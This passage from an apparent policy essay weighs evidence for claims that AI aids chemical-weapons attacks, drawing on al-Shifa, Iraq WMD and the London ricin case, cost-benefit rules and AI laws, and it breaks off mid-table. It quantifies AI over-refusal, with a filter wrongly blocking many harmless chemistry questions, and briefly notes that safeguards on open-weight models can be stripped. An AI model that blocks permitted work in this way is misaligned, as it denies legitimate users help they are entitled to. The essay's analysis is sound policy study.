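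The case against the plant depended heavily on a single soil sample, which a CIA operative had reportedly collected across the road from it. Officials said tests had found a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Shortly before the embassy bombings, White House counterterrorism staff had also written that bin Laden "almost certainly" had access to VX made at a plant in Sudan. The State Department's intelligence bureau strongly doubted the evidence. Even a genuine trace of a chemical in soil does not show who made it, and with only one sample nobody could rule out a mistake in the field or the laboratory.

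American cruise missiles destroyed the Sudanese pharmaceutical plant on 20 August. Clinton announced that it "was involved in the production of materials for chemical weapons" (Karon, 2000, *Clinton Bombs Sudanese Pharmaceutical Plant*). He expressed no uncertainty in that statement, although he himself wondered whether they had hit the right target. On Kent's scale, even "almost certainly" would have left about a 7 per cent chance of being wrong.

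Six months later, the government had still not published the analysis. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that officials would say only that they had a soil sample containing the chemical. By their account, the sample was collected two months before the strike and analysed a month later, which left about a month before the strike to take a second one. The plant's owner went to court in 2000 to disprove both the chemical claim and the supposed link to bin Laden.

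In November 1998 John Gannon, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, defended the evidence as solid and said it fitted a pattern of bin Laden seeking chemical weapons and working with the Sudanese government. The New York Review of Books describes later testimony from Jamal al-Fadl, a former senior employee of bin Laden, as partial but striking corroboration of the claim that al-Qaeda was involved in producing chemical weapons in Khartoum. The general suspicion may therefore have been right, but evidence of activity somewhere in Khartoum does not identify which building to strike.

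### Iraq's chemical weapons, 2002

Suspicion of Iraq was reasonable too. The Special Advisor to the DCI (2004), who reported to the director of central intelligence on the post-war search for weapons, wrote that Iraq had fired or dropped more than 100,000 chemical munitions on Iranian forces and its own people. Iraq had also made false declarations to the United Nations. For a decade, American agencies judged that Iraq could restart production but did not conclude that it had done so on a large scale.

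In October 2002, the US intelligence community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" and that Iraq had resumed making chemical agents. The same summary reported "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile but still estimated it at probably 100 tonnes or more and possibly 500.

The *Case Study* of Iraq by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission that reported in 2005, explains where these judgements came from. A 1999 estimate had put Iraq's stockpile at 10 to 100 tonnes and said that Iraq "could" make another 200 from ingredients it had not accounted for. Analysts based the new minimum of 100 tonnes on the top of the 1999 range. The estimated size of the stockpile was largely calculated from what Iraq could have done.

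The claim about renewed production rested mainly on satellite pictures of a distinctive type of tanker truck, which Iraq had used to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts made three inferences from the pictures:

- The trucks were moving chemical weapons.
- There were so many trucks that Iraq must already have issued the weapons to its forces.
- Iraq must therefore have resumed production within the past year.

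Suppose each inference had an 80 per cent chance of being right if the previous one was. The chain of inferences from the trucks to the conclusion would then have only about a 51 per cent chance of being right. The estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had chemical weapons. The WMD Commission found that analysts had built one judgement on another without carrying the uncertainty forward, and that they should have considered more ordinary explanations, such as the trucks being used for water or firefighting.

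Analysts also believed that truck activity had increased from March 2002. American satellites began photographing many more suspect sites that month, so at least part of the increase may have come from taking more pictures. AI companies could create the same illusion by monitoring chats more closely, which would raise the number of recorded misuse attempts even if people made no more of them.

Reports from human sources added little evidence. The agencies considered none of the reports alleging renewed production "highly reliable" and only six "moderately reliable". One source said that Iraq had built a castor oil factory that could be used to make sarin. Analysts knew that castor beans yield ricin, not sarin, but they took the report to mean that the factory could make both instead of discounting it.

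A CIA analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons "was built on" confidence about its biological weapons. The main source on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories was a defector, code-named Curveball, who had made his story up. Anthropic also relied mainly on biology results when it decided in 2025 to restrict chemical help, but those results came from genuine tests.

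According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the Senate intelligence committee found that the public version of the estimate had dropped caveats and dissenting opinions, which misrepresented what the agencies believed. The committee also criticised the classified version, finding that the main judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by," the underlying reports (quoted in Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*).

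The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and found no credible sign of renewed production. It could not examine every munitions store, but it checked the sites most likely to hold chemical weapons and found only a small number of old munitions. There had been no chemical weapons activity at the depot that analysts had linked most strongly to such weapons.

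The weaker claim, that Iraq could resume chemical weapons production, turned out to be partly correct. The Special Advisor to the DCI reported that Saddam Hussein had never stopped intending to resume a chemical programme once sanctions ended, and that Iraq could probably have made large quantities of sulfur mustard within three to six months. A CIA analyst had told senior officials in mid-2002 that Iraq could restart production within days, so the agencies had probably exaggerated the speed as well. With a realistic timetable and an honest account of the evidence, the weaker claim would still have been defensible after the war, though it would have been a less persuasive argument for going to war.

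The Iraq War and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American service members. The American case for war also included biological and nuclear claims, so these deaths can't all be attributed to the chemical ones. The invasion also helped create the kind of alliance that American officials had feared, between members of al-Qaeda and former officials of Saddam's government. From late 2006 to mid-2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs. The man who led the CIA's operations against the bombers later said that victims were dying from the blasts, not the chlorine.

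### The London ricin case, 2003

In January 2003 British police raided a flat in north London, and a team from Porton Down, the defence ministry's laboratory, tested it for poisons. According to The Irish Times' *Scare stories about terrorist threat blown away*, the team's field equipment registered ricin. The detectors were highly sensitive because missing a poison could have been fatal, but this also made false alarms more likely. A few days later the laboratory established that there was no ricin, but the message that reached London reportedly said there was.

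Anthropic's rule-out tests work on the same principle as the detectors. A positive result from either is a good reason to run a more exact test before announcing anything.

In *The role of the media in the terror plot that never was*, Bawdon (2011) writes that nobody has explained how the false positive reached the media as fact. Porton Down took a further three months to tell the police or the government that there was no ricin. Before it did, in February 2003, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, cited the London find to the UN Security Council as evidence of a "sinister nexus" between al-Qaeda and Saddam Hussein, which made it part of the argument for invading Iraq.

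Two years passed before the British public learned that there had been no ricin. This emerged at a trial that lasted seven months and cost an estimated £20 million. The jury cleared four of the five defendants. JURIST's *Al Qaeda suspect convicted in UK poison plot* (2005) reports that the court convicted the fifth, Kamel Bourgass, of conspiring to cause a public nuisance with poisons or explosives, but not of conspiracy to murder. He was already serving a life sentence for killing a police officer during a raid.

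Bourgass had written notes on poisons and the jury found a conspiracy, so Bawdon goes too far in concluding that there was never any plot. An Algerian court also sentenced another man, Mohamed Meguerba, to ten years for masterminding the plot, according to JURIST's *Algeria sentences UK ricin plot leader to 10 years* (2005). Much of the case began with what Meguerba told interrogators in Algeria, and statements made in custody deserve more caution than physical evidence. The fairest conclusion is that at least one man wanted to hurt or frighten people with poison but had not made any ricin.

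Officials were reluctant to accept that. After the acquittals, Peter Clarke, the head of anti-terrorist policing, called this a "hugely serious plot" because of what it had the potential to do, according to the legal magazine The Justice Gap. No poison had been found, so he was again making a claim about what was possible, which the verdicts could not refute.

### Do warnings advertise the weapon?

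A false alarm could lead to a real attack if public warnings give people the idea. The best-known evidence for this is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, then bin Laden's deputy, sent to al-Qaeda's military commander on 15 April 1999. Journalists found it on a computer in Afghanistan after the Taliban fell. In the English translation in *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program*, al-Zawahiri wrote of chemical and biological weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said Western officials had done this by repeatedly voicing concern that the weapons were simple to make from common materials.

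The passage is good evidence of what al-Zawahiri thought, or at least of what he wanted a colleague to think. He had no obvious reason to embarrass Western officials in private writing. He and the commander began a chemical and biological weapons programme the following month, which fits the idea that the warnings had an effect. English versions of the passage use the same wording and probably derive from one translation, so their agreement does not confirm that the translation is accurate.

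We can't conclude from the message that al-Qaeda would have ignored these weapons if Western officials had kept quiet. Al-Zawahiri had also been reading a book on the subject, and the sarin attack in Tokyo four years earlier had been news around the world. His account also fits poorly with al-Fadl's testimony. Al-Fadl had been talking to the Americans since 1996, so any chemical work he knew about in Khartoum took place years before the message. If he was right, some people in al-Qaeda were interested in these weapons long before al-Zawahiri says the enemy drew their attention to them.

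The idea didn't take al-Qaeda very far at first, either. *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program* puts the new programme's budget at only $2,000 to $4,000. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of al-Qaeda in Afghanistan concludes that American agencies were right to judge that the group had limited ability to cause mass casualties with such weapons. Asahara also followed American warnings and came to suspect that they were a trick. The two cases show that some leaders pay attention to public warnings, but they don't show how often a warning creates an attacker.

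The claim that the weapons were easy to make interested al-Zawahiri, so officials and journalists have reason to be careful with phrases such as "anyone with a chatbot", which suggest the same thing without evidence. A warning that also described how Aum and Islamic State struggled would be more accurate and less attractive to someone choosing a weapon.

### What over-restricting AI could cost

An AI developer that acts on a poorly supported claim about chemical weapons will usually make its model refuse more questions, and most of the people it refuses will be harmless. Suppose a chatbot receives a million chemistry questions, ten of them from people planning harm, and a filter stops nine of those ten. If the filter also wrongly stops 1 per cent of the harmless questions, it will block about 10,000 of them, or about 1,100 for each malicious question it stops.

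Many of those 10,000 would lose only a few minutes. Others might be toxicologists, poison-centre staff or safety officers, who ask about toxic chemicals because their job is to protect people from them. If the OPCW used AI to anticipate unlisted dangerous chemicals, as its advisers have suggested, that work would be hard for a filter to distinguish from an attempt to invent a weapon. A developer could verify such users and give them wider access, but a student or a small company might find it harder to qualify than a government laboratory would.

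A developer can measure how often its model refuses harmless requests by including some in its refusal tests, as BioTIER does for biology. Reflection AI's published results include no chemical equivalent, so they can't show how often Beam refuses harmless requests from working chemists. A chemical version would need ordinary questions from industry, medicine and farming that sound alarming out of context.

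Restrictions on data could do more damage than refusals. Drug companies rely on toxicity predictors trained on data about known poisons. Some chemists propose that publishers or governments withhold the most alarming data. This would make misuse harder, but it might also make the predictors worse at recognising the most dangerous molecules. The size of this effect would depend on which data were withheld, and developers could measure it by training the same model with and without those data.

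Acting on unevidenced claims may also divert money and attention. Arnold and Mauroni fear that speculation about new threats will spread the same funding over more kinds of weapon and weaken the defences that troops already have. This is their professional judgement, and they give no figure for what AI scenarios have diverted. They also blame the Trump administration for moves to shrink or close several offices that dealt with these weapons, including the FBI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate, but they do not suggest that AI was the reason.

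Concern about AI may also be focused on the wrong threats. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) describes attention to mass-destruction threats as laudable, but points to cases that have already happened, such as Islamic State operatives asking AI for help with homemade bombs and remote-controlled vehicles to carry them. AI-related cases are better documented for explosives than for chemical weapons, so a developer who can hire only one specialist would have a good argument for choosing an explosives expert. In practice, the same monitoring team can look for both kinds of misuse.

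The third harm is lost credibility. Arnold and Mauroni write that after the invasion of Iraq turned up no stockpiles, American policymakers moved on from the whole subject of unconventional weapons, and national security guidance discussed it less and less. Meanwhile, Russia, Syria, North Korea and Iran kept developing or using such weapons, and the US government improvised its response to Syria's chemical weapons. Arnold and Mauroni present this as a history and do not test other explanations for the neglect, such as fatigue with Middle Eastern wars.

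Warnings about AI may lose credibility too, but this is still a prediction based on an analogy with Iraq. People may stop listening gradually, because a claim that AI "could" help a poisoner never fails as visibly as the search for Iraq's stockpile did. A developer that describes each new model as potentially dangerous will struggle to be heard if it later has direct evidence that a model can guide a novice through a synthesis.

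### How far the comparison holds

A defender of AI safeguards can reply that intelligence agencies and politicians failed in these cases, and that the failures had nothing to do with software. For Iraq, the politicians' role is hard to assess. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the agencies' assessments and blamed scarce intelligence and poor analysis instead. But it was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used" those assessments, according to SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*.

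The errors of analysis are less specific to intelligence work. Officials trusted a single indicator, let their confidence about another kind of weapon make them more confident about chemical ones, and left out caveats when they addressed the public. People who write about AI can make the same mistakes. But American analysts could not inspect Iraqi depots before the war, while an AI developer can promptly test its own model and let outsiders repeat the test, so it has less excuse than the analysts had for relying on suspicion for long.

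Safeguards also do far less harm than war. A company can relax a filter in its next release if it proves unnecessary, but nobody could undo the invasion or the strike on al-Shifa. Refusing a question can therefore reasonably require less evidence than firing a missile. This argument works best for measures that are easy to reverse. A law that restricts chemical data or bans the release of model weights would be harder to undo than a filter, so it needs better evidence.

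The long record of failed chemical plots may also be a poor guide to the future. Al-Qaeda in 1999 and Bourgass in 2003 had books, notes and human contacts, but no system that could answer questions about a failed experiment. Their failures show only how difficult the work was for people without such help. Many would-be attackers have had some scientific or technical education, which they could build on with such help.

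Governments have also missed real threats, as Japanese police did with Aum Shinrikyo. In May 1998 the CIA called off a plan to capture bin Laden in Afghanistan, partly because senior officials thought the risk to civilians was too high. An officer in the field had estimated about a 40 per cent chance of capturing or killing him. Ten weeks later, al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. The 9/11 Commission does not condemn the decision and notes that officials had to make it without hindsight.

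A missed threat can also help cause the next false alarm. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American agencies had seriously underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, and the WMD Commission found that discovering this had a major influence on their later assessments. Having been deceived once, analysts came to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding something, and by 2002 they were in effect asking for proof that it had no weapons.

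## Precaution: the case for acting before the evidence is in

Some analysts wanted proof that Iraq had no weapons, which nobody could supply. But it is often reasonable to ask for evidence of safety first, as regulators do with new medicines. The precautionary principle applies this attitude to policy. In its usual form, it holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying protection against a potentially serious harm.

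For AI and chemical weapons, the argument has four premises:

1. An AI-assisted chemical attack could do severe and irreversible harm.
2. Real attacks provide evidence only after they have claimed victims.
3. AI improves faster than researchers can complete studies of it.
4. Some safeguards are cheap.

The conclusion is that developers and governments should act now.

### How well the premises fit chemical weapons

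Death and permanent injury are irreversible however few people suffer them, but people often imagine harm on the scale of a pandemic. A chemical agent can't multiply and spread as a virus can, so it harms only the people it reaches. Aum Shinrikyo's two sarin attacks killed 20 people, and few of the attacks in Gupta's database caused 100 or more casualties. States have killed far more people with chemicals, but a safeguard on a public chatbot would do little to stop a state.

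The harm from a chemical attack is more local than that from a pandemic, so a government would probably have time to tighten controls before a second attack, which it might not have in a pandemic. Learning from experience is therefore less dangerous with chemical weapons, although the first attack would still harm people.

Evidence can also come from failed plots, requests to chatbots and trials with harmless compounds, none of which requires anyone to be harmed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns against trusting a record free of disasters, citing the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 after nine successful launches. According to the paper, those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings, so there was evidence of danger before the disaster.

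The premise about speed is largely right. The second *International AI Safety Report* says that advances in AI quickly made earlier uplift studies out of date, and its own evidence stops two months before its publication in February 2026. Some evidence may never arrive. Researchers who test whether AI helps with real weapons, or who publish the results, risk breaking national security laws or weapons treaties, so they use harmless stand-in tasks. Waiting will not produce the missing evidence unless somebody funds safe ways to gather it. However, researchers' knowledge about obtaining materials or handling poisons goes out of date more slowly than benchmark scores do.

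Whether a safeguard is cheap depends on whether users' losses are counted along with the developer's spending. A filter may cost a developer little to run, but it wastes users' time when it wrongly blocks their questions. The filter in the earlier example wrongly blocked about 10,000 questions in every million. If each blocked question wastes $10 worth of time, and a chatbot receives 500 million chemistry questions a year, users lose time worth $50 million a year. Paying chemists to test a model before release doesn't affect users, except perhaps through a short delay.

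Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion "act now" leaves open which action to take. Most of the published debate about evidence and AI policy is about that choice.

### The dispute over waiting for evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. It attributes the dilemma partly to the speed of AI, since the best models improve noticeably from month to month while legislation can take years. It also points to developers, who keep much of what they know private and bear only part of the consequences when their products harm other people. The report is meant to inform governments and makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves them to resolve the dilemma.

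Casper and colleagues think that calls for more evidence often make the dilemma worse. They were responding partly to the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had opposed the bill in an open letter, saying there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties or help create weapons. Newsom said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

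Industries have used such demands to delay regulation before. Casper and colleagues print a passage from Lofgren's letter beside a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and invite readers to guess which is which. This shows only that the wording is similar, since an honest request for evidence can sound like a cynical one. Tobacco is also an imperfect comparison for chemical weapons, because cigarettes were already killing people while their makers denied it, whereas AI developers have issued many of the warnings about their own products.

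Their argument about who holds the evidence is stronger. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of a product, because an opponent could use the document in court. A developer that suspects a problem may therefore have a reason not to investigate it. The public learned from a newspaper, not from OpenAI, that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons. A government that waits for evidence may be relying on companies to volunteer it.

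Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, such as a ban on releasing a certain model. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to assess risks, report incidents or admit outside testers. They argue that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 such measures, and in February 2025 they judged that the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for studying AI.

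One of their main targets was a 2024 essay by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, who wanted "highly committal" policies to meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues objected that the essay's proposals were vague and that five of the 17 researchers had not disclosed ties to industry. Such ties are a reason to check the essay's argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

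In 2025 the same 17 researchers and three others made a fuller case, this time disclosing industry ties. They acknowledged that tobacco and oil companies had exploited scientific uncertainty, and argued that governments should use policy to generate evidence. They recommended incentives for testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring after release, and legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. All of these have close counterparts in the list of 15.

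The two groups therefore largely agree on what governments should do first, though Bommasani's group gives more weight to marginal risk. For chemical weapons, both positions support requiring developers to publish chemical test results separately from biological ones.

Casper and colleagues go too far when they call the cost of process rules "practically negligible" next to the large-scale risks of AI. They compare a cost that companies will certainly bear with harms that may never happen, and they don't estimate how likely any of those harms is, which the comparison requires.

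### A rule for deciding when to act

A simple rule is to adopt a measure when the loss it can be expected to prevent each year exceeds its yearly cost:

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

Here *p* is the annual probability of a serious chemical attack that would not have happened without AI, *L* is the loss from such an attack, *r* is the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and *C* is the measure's annual cost.

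Suppose an attack would cost $10 billion and a measure would avert 10 per cent of the expected loss. If an attack were certain every year, the measure would save $1 billion a year. The measure is therefore worthwhile at $50 million a year if *p*, the annual probability of an attack, is above 5 per cent, and at $5 million a year if *p* is above 0.5 per cent.

The assumed loss matters a great deal. If a government counts each death as a loss of $10 million, then $10 billion represents 1,000 deaths, or 50 times as many as Aum's two attacks caused. The next table keeps *r* at 10 per cent and lowers the loss.

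| Loss from one attack | Probability needed for a $50 million measure | Probability needed for a $5 million measure |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 5% | 0.5% |
| $1 billion | 50% | 5% |
| $200 million (20 deaths, nothing else counted) | Never worthwhile | 25% |

The last row understates the harm Aum did because it leaves out the thousands of people who fell ill and the disruption to Tokyo. Still, it shows that a measure well worth its cost against a catastrophe can be a poor use of money against a smaller attack.

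We cannot tell from the four years without a recorded AI-enabled attack whether *p* is nearer to 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent. If the loss would be $10 billion, the $5 million measure is justified at every rate in that range, but the $50 million measure is not. People who disagree about the danger can therefore still agree on the cheaper measure.

Advocates of safeguards tend to say little about *r*. A filter on one chatbot averts nothing if the attacker switches to an equally helpful model. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, people can remove safeguards from open-weight models, and protections on specialised chemical and biological tools lag behind those on chatbots. The report cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3 per cent had any safeguards. The figure for chemistry tools may differ, but switching tools matters in either field. If switching reduces *r*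 from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, even the $5 million measure needs a *p* above 5 per cent.

Measures outside AI can do better on this test. Bommasani's group suggests strengthening defences at later steps, such as the sale of materials, because this also protects against attackers who never use AI. The value of such measures therefore depends on the probability of any serious chemical attack. If that is 3 per cent a year, including 0.5 percentage points from AI-enabled attacks, a measure that averts a tenth of all losses is worth $30 million a year, while one that averts a tenth of only the AI-enabled losses is worth $5 million.

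The rule can also put a value on evidence. Suppose a government thinks *p* is equally likely to be 8 per cent or 0.4 per cent. The $50 million measure would then save an average of $42 million a year, so it fails the test. But if a study could reveal the true figure, the government would adopt the measure only if *p* were 8 per cent, when it would save $80 million a year, or $30 million after costs. There is an even chance of that, so the study is worth up to $15 million for each year its answer remains valid. Real studies are less conclusive and go out of date, so they are worth less, but the calculation supports paying for research even when the evidence does not yet justify a restriction.

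### When the imagined loss has no limit

The main objection to precaution is that a large enough loss can justify any measure. If *L* is $100 trillion, the $50 million measure is justified at a yearly probability of one in 200,000, which no study could distinguish from zero. If the loss has no limit, any probability above zero justifies the measure, and the same reasoning would justify closing university chemistry departments.

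Some advocates warn of a loss without estimating its size or probability. Chaudhry and Klein, for example, write that AI "could reverse the progress made in the last fifty years" towards abolishing chemical weapons. That would be a very large loss, but without those estimates a reader can't tell how much it would be worth spending to prevent it. Among other measures, they want the law to hold developers strictly liable (responsible even without negligence) when their systems facilitate chemical or biological attacks.

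Restrictions also carry speculative harms. A model that refuses questions about nerve agents might have helped someone find an antidote, and a delayed drug-discovery program might have produced a cancer treatment. Anyone who counts an imagined attack in favour of a restriction must also count these imagined cures against it. If both sides can assume unlimited losses, the precautionary principle supports both imposing the restriction and rejecting it, so it gives no guidance.

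Casper and colleagues cite a related objection from the book *AI Snake Oil*, in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk from human-level AI because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate against. The objection has less force for chemical weapons, because past attacks give a rough range for *L*, and the range has an upper limit because a poison does not reproduce. The case for precaution is therefore less open to abuse for chemical weapons than for pandemics or runaway AI, but it also justifies less precaution.

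That advantage disappears when a policy treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as one category. The possible loss from a pandemic can then justify refusing questions about industrial chemicals. A developer can avoid this by estimating *p*, *L* and *r* separately for each kind of weapon.

Chaudhry and Klein use irreversibility better when they point out that nobody can recall a model's weights after their release. A company that delays release for a few months of chemical testing can still publish the weights afterwards. This is a good reason to test before release, even if the expected harm is modest, but it doesn't justify withholding the weights indefinitely.

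### How laws write possibility into duty

Lawmakers have already imposed legal duties based on claims about what AI could do. The wording of these duties varies, which affects how much evidence a developer needs before it must act.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most openly precautionary. The code is voluntary, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but developers who don't follow it must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers begin in August 2026. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) invoke the precautionary principle by name for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, and ask developers to consider where current trends in research and adoption are heading. Nordmann would recognise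 this as extrapolation, although the code uses it to decide which risks to examine, not to assume that they will occur.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that developers who follow the code must always assess four specified risks, including CBRN. They must do this even without evidence of a chemical danger. METR, which tests AI models, published an example of a company policy based mainly on the code. That policy, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), describes the CBRN category as "risks from enabling" such attacks or accidents. On its own, "enabling" means only that the harm is possible, and the developer must still estimate how likely and how severe it would be.

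California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, has a higher bar. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed SB 1047 as a stricter version of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published between the two bills, recommended "evidence-generating policy" because current evidence was so limited. SB 53 mostly follows that advice by requiring large developers to publish their safety policies and summaries of their risk assessments, and by protecting whistleblowers.

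*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do so is by "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical weapon. The definition specifies the amount of harm and the kind of help involved, but gives no figure for probability. Large developers must describe how they identify models with capabilities that "could pose" such a risk, so their duty also depends on a claim about what is possible.

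SB 53 also contains a version of the marginal risk test. It excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of broadly trained model behind a chatbot. A developer can therefore defend itself by showing that the information is in a textbook, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot also provides it. This partly guards against danger building up gradually from one model to the next.

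The California law fits chemical weapons poorly in some ways. The legislature's findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but chemical weapons appear only in the definition. Developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk within 15 days of discovering it, but a chatbot-assisted poisoning of ten people would fall below the threshold of 50, as would probably most of the attacks in Gupta's database. The law could miss smaller cases that might give early warning of a larger one. The law also doesn't cover a specialised molecule generator like the one in the 2022 experiment, because it applies only to broadly trained models that used a very large amount of computing power.

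New York's RAISE Act began with stricter wording about cause. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compared RAISE with SB 53 while RAISE was still a bill, and reported that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. "Probable" means about 75 per cent on Kent's scale, and no serious estimate puts the chance that a given model will lead to a chemical attack anywhere near that. Courts may read the phrase more loosely, as something a reasonable developer should have expected. Even so, a developer could more easily argue that an attack was not a probable consequence than that its model could not have posed a risk. This comparison concerns the bill and is not a guide to the final act.

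### Agreeing in advance on what evidence will count

A conditional, or if-then, commitment specifies in advance what evidence will trigger a particular action. Unlike the "if and then" reasoning that Nordmann criticised, it requires someone to show that the condition is true before the action is taken. Bommasani's group notes that governments use such arrangements in fiscal, climate and disaster policy. People who disagree about whether or when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

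Many AI developers have adopted the idea. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, although these vary in the risks they cover and in what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Google DeepMind's framework includes an early warning, which gives the company time to prepare before a model reaches the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the company's first model to trigger one for chemical and biological risk, and the company responded with additional safeguards.

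The EU code has similar requirements. Developers must define levels of risk and describe the safeguards they would need at each one. They must also estimate when a model will exceed the highest level their existing models have reached, and explain their assumptions. They may give the estimate as a range or a set of probabilities, and a forecast with dates and odds can turn out to be wrong.

A developer might commit to limiting detailed laboratory help in chemistry to verified users within 30 days of a specified test result. That result could be that people with one year of college chemistry complete a harmless laboratory task at least twice as often with a model as with the internet alone, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The numbers are illustrative, but the condition should be one that the developer, its critics and its customers can all check.

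Such a commitment fails if nobody runs the trial, and a developer that dislikes the consequence has a reason not to run it. A deadline would help, if a temporary restriction took effect when no result had appeared by then. Companies can also rewrite their own rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report* finds no established way to validate a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable.

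Most published commitments call for adding safeguards as models become more capable. If evidence can only tighten the rules, a precautionary restriction will stay in place even after good trials find no uplift. A commitment could instead specify the result that would lift the restriction, such as two large trials in a row whose intervals exclude a doubling of the success rate. Developers would then have a reason to pay for the trials, and critics of the restriction would know what evidence to produce.

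## How to assess a claim, step by step

In October 2026 The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats* carried remarks by Cassandra Simmons-Brown, an acting deputy assistant secretary of war in the US government. She said that the combination of "super intelligent systems", automated chemistry, 3D printing and drones was "rapidly lowering traditional barriers to chemical weapon acquisition and use". A policy adviser who has to respond to a sentence like this can't run a laboratory trial first, but can work through six steps in an afternoon:

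1. Restate the claim with its user, tool, stage of the attack, comparison and date.
2. Find the original source.
3. Grade the evidence.
4. Ask what result would show the claim to be false.
5. Attach a range of probabilities.
6. Match the response to the grade of the evidence and to what is at stake.

Restating a claim usually exposes gaps in it. Simmons-Brown named two stages, acquisition and use, and placed the change in the present. The quotation doesn't specify who benefits or how high the barriers were before. Simmons-Brown also credited several technologies, so even good evidence that barriers had fallen would not show how much AI contributed. If the speaker won't clarify, the adviser can write down the narrowest and broadest plausible versions and assess both.

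The adviser finds the source by following each citation back to someone who ran an experiment, read the chat logs or investigated a case. This also prevents double counting. Jogalekar's article, the Future of Life Institute's brief and the report by the OPCW's advisers all rely on the 2022 drug-discovery experiment, so for that point they count as one piece of evidence. Simmons-Brown cited nothing in the quoted sentence, and unless her office can supply more, her claim stays at the lowest grade.

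### Grades of evidence

| Grade | What someone has observed | What it usually justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Nothing that others can check | Asking for the evidence |
| Demonstration in principle | One step worked under research conditions | Tests of who else could do it, and talks with the tool's makers |
| Model test | An AI system answered questions or completed tasks | Safeguards on that model that are cheap and easy to reverse |
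| Trial with people | People did better, or no better, with AI than without it | Longer-lasting decisions about the kind of task tested |
| Misuse attempt | Someone sought harmful help from an AI system | Action against that user, and repairs to any safeguard that failed |
| Confirmed use | A court, official body or published investigation found that AI contributed to a real plot or attack | A search for similar cases, and changes to the controls that failed |

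The grade depends on the kind of evidence, whichever side it supports, so a trial that finds no uplift gets the same grade as one that finds a lot. The order of the grades is only approximate, because they cover evidence relevant to different questions. A misuse attempt is evidence that somebody wants to do harm, but it is weaker evidence than a trial of whether AI would help them. Evidence from biology keeps its grade for claims about biology, but to apply it to a claim about chemistry, the adviser also needs a reason to think the two tasks are alike.

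Before estimating how likely a claim is, the adviser should check that some result could contradict it. "AI could help someone make a chemical weapon" is too vague to test and should be replaced with a claim such as "students succeed at this task twice as often with AI." The adviser should then write down a low and a high estimate, along with the evidence that would change them. If the low estimate supports doing nothing and the high one supports a new law, more evidence is probably the most useful thing to pay for.

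If the possible loss is large, the decision rule for precaution can justify a cheap measure on weak evidence, even when the table suggests doing less. The adviser should then say that the size of the possible loss is the reason for the measure, so that nobody later mistakes the measure for proof of the danger.

### A worked example

The OPCW's advisers write in their plain-language summary that some AI tools could be misused "to design harmful chemicals more quickly or with less specialised expertise". The claim is about design, which is only part of the first of the five stages of an attack. The advisers don't say who would use the tools. From the rest of their report, the tools appear to be molecule generators, toxicity predictors and synthesis planners. The advisers imply that the comparison is with the same person working without AI, and that the misuse is already possible.

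The word "or" makes the sentence true even if the tools save time but require as much expertise as ever. Anyone who wants to restrict the tools because of what beginners might do needs evidence that they reduce the expertise required.

| Part of the claim | Best evidence behind it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Software can propose chemicals that it predicts to be very toxic | The 2022 experiment | Demonstration in principle |
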